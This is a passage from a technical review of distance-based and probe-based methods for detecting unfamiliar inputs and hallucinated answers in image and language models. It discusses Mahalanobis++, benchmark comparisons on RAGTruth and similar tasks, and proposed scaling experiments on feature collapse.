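Later work found that the Mahalanobis distance performs very unevenly across pretrained image models. *Mahalanobis++* (Mueller and Hein, 2025) traces this to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary much more in some models than in others. Large differences in length violate the detector's assumption that features are Gaussian with a shared covariance.

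This can hide a novel input. Suppose class A's features point along the first axis and class B's along the second. In each class, half the vectors have length 7 and half have length 13, and the standard deviation perpendicular to the class's axis is 0.3. The shared covariance is the average of the two classes' covariances, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 along both axes. A novel input with features (10, 3) is ten of class A's standard deviations from the first axis, but its squared Mahalanobis distance from class A is about 2.0, the average for familiar inputs.

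Mueller and Hein rescale every feature vector to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians. In the example, this removes most of the variation along each axis, so the novel input's squared distance rises to about 142, while the average for familiar inputs is still 2. They report consistent improvements across 44 models with different architectures and kinds of pretraining, the broadest evidence that density methods can work on large image models.

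However, rescaling removes information about the length of the feature vector. An input with features (1, 0) is unusually close to the origin, and the original distance places it more than four standard deviations from class A's mean. After rescaling, it is indistinguishable from an ordinary member of class A. If unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors, as one theory of neural collapse predicts, the lost information would have helped identify them. The gains on 44 models suggest that this loss usually matters less than the improved fit.

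### Distances between generated answers

A language model that generates text has no fixed set of classes, and each answer consists of many tokens. To apply the Mahalanobis distance, researchers must first turn each answer into a single vector. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, do this as follows:

1. Take a reference set of about 1,000 examples from the task's training data.
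2. For each answer, record the model's hidden state (its internal vector at a given layer) at every generated token, and average these vectors.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the averages over the reference set.
4. For a new answer, compute the same average and its Mahalanobis distance from the reference mean.

They also test two variants. The relative distance is the answer's distance from the task minus its distance from a background distribution, which they fit to C4, a large collection of web text. An answer at distance 30 from the task and 10 from the background scores 20, while one at distances 50 and 45 scores 5. The second answer is farther from both but gets the lower score, so this variant detects a departure from the task towards ordinary web text, not novelty in general. The robust distance first reduces the number of dimensions, then estimates the covariance in a way that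 limits the influence of outliers.

The comparison covers 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. RAGTruth contains answers based on supplied documents, and human annotators marked the unsupported statements. In PreciseWikiQA, models answer short factual questions, and in LongWiki they write long factual answers. In NonExistentRefusal, they answer questions about made-up things, and treating these things as real counts as an error. The comparison uses Mistral-7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, all from 2023, because RAGTruth has human labels for their answers.

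The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged over the three models. Sequence probability is the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. Claim-conditioned probability takes the likely alternatives to each token and measures how much of their probability falls on words that keep the meaning instead of contradicting it. The method in the last row simply treats longer answers as more uncertain.

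| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust distance | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

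The ordinary and relative distances were each among the five worst-performing scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and the robust distance was among them in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer need not look unusual, because the model generates it the same way as a true one. They advise against using these distances on a dataset without first validating them on it.

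Their explanation accounts for AUROCs near 0.5 but not for 0.27, where the distance usually ranked answers in the wrong order. Reversing the ranking would give 0.73 on RAGTruth, higher than the average of any of the 46 scores on that task, so the distance does carry information about errors there.

The mix of right and wrong answers in the reference sets may explain part of this. Wrong answers were the majority in all 12 combinations, from 57% for Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth to 96% for Llama 2 7B on NonExistentRefusal. If the reference sets had a similar mix, their centres lay close to a typical wrong answer. A model's rare refusals to discuss a made-up thing would then look unusual, although they are correct. This can't be the whole explanation, since wrong answers were just as common on PreciseWikiQA, where the distance performed at chance level.

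Answer length may also matter. If the hidden states of different tokens vary independently with a spread of 1, their average has a spread of 0.2 over 25 tokens and 0.05 over 400, so long answers would lie closer to the centre. Long answers are also more often wrong on RAGTruth, where the error rate for Llama 2 13B rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest.

The reference sets were also small. Hidden states in the two 7B models have 4,096 dimensions, so a covariance estimated from 1,000 answers has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions. As with DDU's ImageNet classes, these directions can dominate the distance computed for a new answer.

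The results for HUQ-MD, another of the 46 scores, hint that this happened. HUQ-MD converts the distance and the perplexity (a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens are on average) into percentiles relative to the training examples, then averages the two. Its AUROCs matched those of perplexity alone to two decimals on all four tasks. This would happen if every new answer were further from the centre than every training answer, because the distance percentile would then always be 100% and could not affect the ranking.

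The good results for probability scores also call for caution, because sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer and so partly measures length. When Agnimo and colleagues compared RAGTruth answers of similar length, sequence probability still ranked Mistral's errors well, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but it was near or below chance for both Llama models. The best-performing score also depended heavily on the task.

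### Trained probes and changes of task

If a distance performs poorly, the hidden states may lack information about errors, or the distance may not use it. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is correct, helps distinguish the two cases. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 19 kinds of features from five newer models with 4 to 12 billion weights. Their seven datasets contain short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

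One kind of feature, SATMD, is based on the Mahalanobis distance. Unlike the construction above, it uses only correct answers as the reference, computes a distance at every layer, and measures each token's distance before averaging. For example, if two tokens lie at −3 and 3 around a centre of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, averaging their distances gives 3, while averaging their vectors first gives a distance of 0.

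The table shows AUROCs for linear probes. The first column of results averages over all five models and seven datasets. The other two are for Qwen-3-8B only, tested on questions from another dataset with the same format or from a different format. Internal variance combines the spread of an answer's hidden states across layers with the entropy of its token probabilities.

| Features given to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
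|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Distances at every layer (SATMD) | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |
| SATMD and token probability | 0.660 | 0.578 | 0.515 |
| Token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

On familiar datasets, a probe on the last hidden state did much better than one on the distances. The hidden states therefore contain information about errors that is missing from the distances, which record how far a vector lies from the centre but not in which direction. Feature collapse probably doesn't explain the weak distances here, because a simple classifier could still find the differences in the hidden states.

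The SATMD probe also had a high average calibration error, 0.62 compared with 0.22 for the last hidden state. Small reference sets could explain this as well. The probe was trained on the same answers that defined the reference distribution, and these lie closer to the centre than new answers. A probe that associated large distances with errors would then reject nearly every new answer, although most were correct.

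When the answer format changed, the distances did worse than chance. A reference distribution fitted to answers such as "Answer: B" makes every free-form answer look distant, whether it is true or false. The probe on the last hidden state also lost most of its advantage, so the problem is not specific to distances. Internal variance was the most robust to the change. It compares one answer's representations across layers, so it doesn't need a reference set, although the probe that uses it still needs labelled answers.

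A harder test gave a similar result for probes on hidden states. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on 256 factual claims from biographies written by Qwen-3-8B. Its AUROC was 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but averaged only 0.62 on eight further sets of claims about topics such as cities, films and inventions. The energy score, a simple probability score that requires no training, averaged 0.68 on those eight sets, so a probe trained on labels from one subject can perform worse than an untrained score on other subjects.

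### Which inputs count as familiar

A language model's training data include its pretraining text, the examples used for fine-tuning and, in many models, answers that people or other models have rated. A question about a rare disease, for example, may resemble many pretraining documents but none of the fine-tuning examples, so its distance from the training data depends on which source the researcher chooses. For many models, the pretraining text is not public.

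The experiments above avoid this difficulty by using a small reference set from the task itself. Test questions from that task are in-distribution by design, so the experiments test whether distance ranks errors. Postels and colleagues had already found that density scores do this poorly on images. On NonExistentRefusal, even the reference questions are about made-up things, so an invented name looks normal.

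Distance from a reference set can still help if a system has a narrow purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its insurance policies could use past customer questions as the reference set and flag a request for medical advice. This is close to the CLINC test, in which SNGP did well. But this method detects questions outside the intended use, which the model may still answer well.

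A general-purpose model poses a harder problem, which is detecting the facts it has not learned. A question about an obscure village and one about a capital city can have almost the same wording and similar hidden states, but the model may be able to answer only one correctly. How often the relevant fact appeared in pretraining would be more informative than how unusual the question looks.

### Measuring collapse as models grow

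The comparisons in this section measure how well scores detect unfamiliar inputs or errors, not whether distinct inputs share features, so they don't show whether feature collapse becomes more or less common as models grow. It may become less common, because larger models usually have more features, and because training to predict the next token favors retaining more detail than training to predict a class label. Almost any detail of a text may help to predict a later word. But fine-tuning a model of any size on a narrow task may still remove details.

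A direct test would need models of several sizes with the same training data and procedure. Pythia, a family of language models from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion weights, meets this condition and has public training data. The test would also need inputs that are certainly unfamiliar to the models. The most reliable way to get them is to remove a topic from the data before pretraining, which requires training new models.

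Researchers could then apply both tests proposed earlier for image networks, comparing distances to the nearest training example and training a classifier to separate the removed topic from familiar ones. Nearest distances are preferable to Mahalanobis distances here because a covariance matrix takes more data to estimate in wider models, and the estimation error could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

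Researchers should measure several layers, since a difference can disappear late in the network, and should do so both before and after fine-tuning. They could also vary the width of the hidden states while keeping the total number of weights about the same, to separate the effect of having more features from other effects of size. They should include paraphrases as well as pairs of texts that differ in meaning, because a model that gives two paraphrases the same features has lost only the difference in wording, which most tasks don't need.
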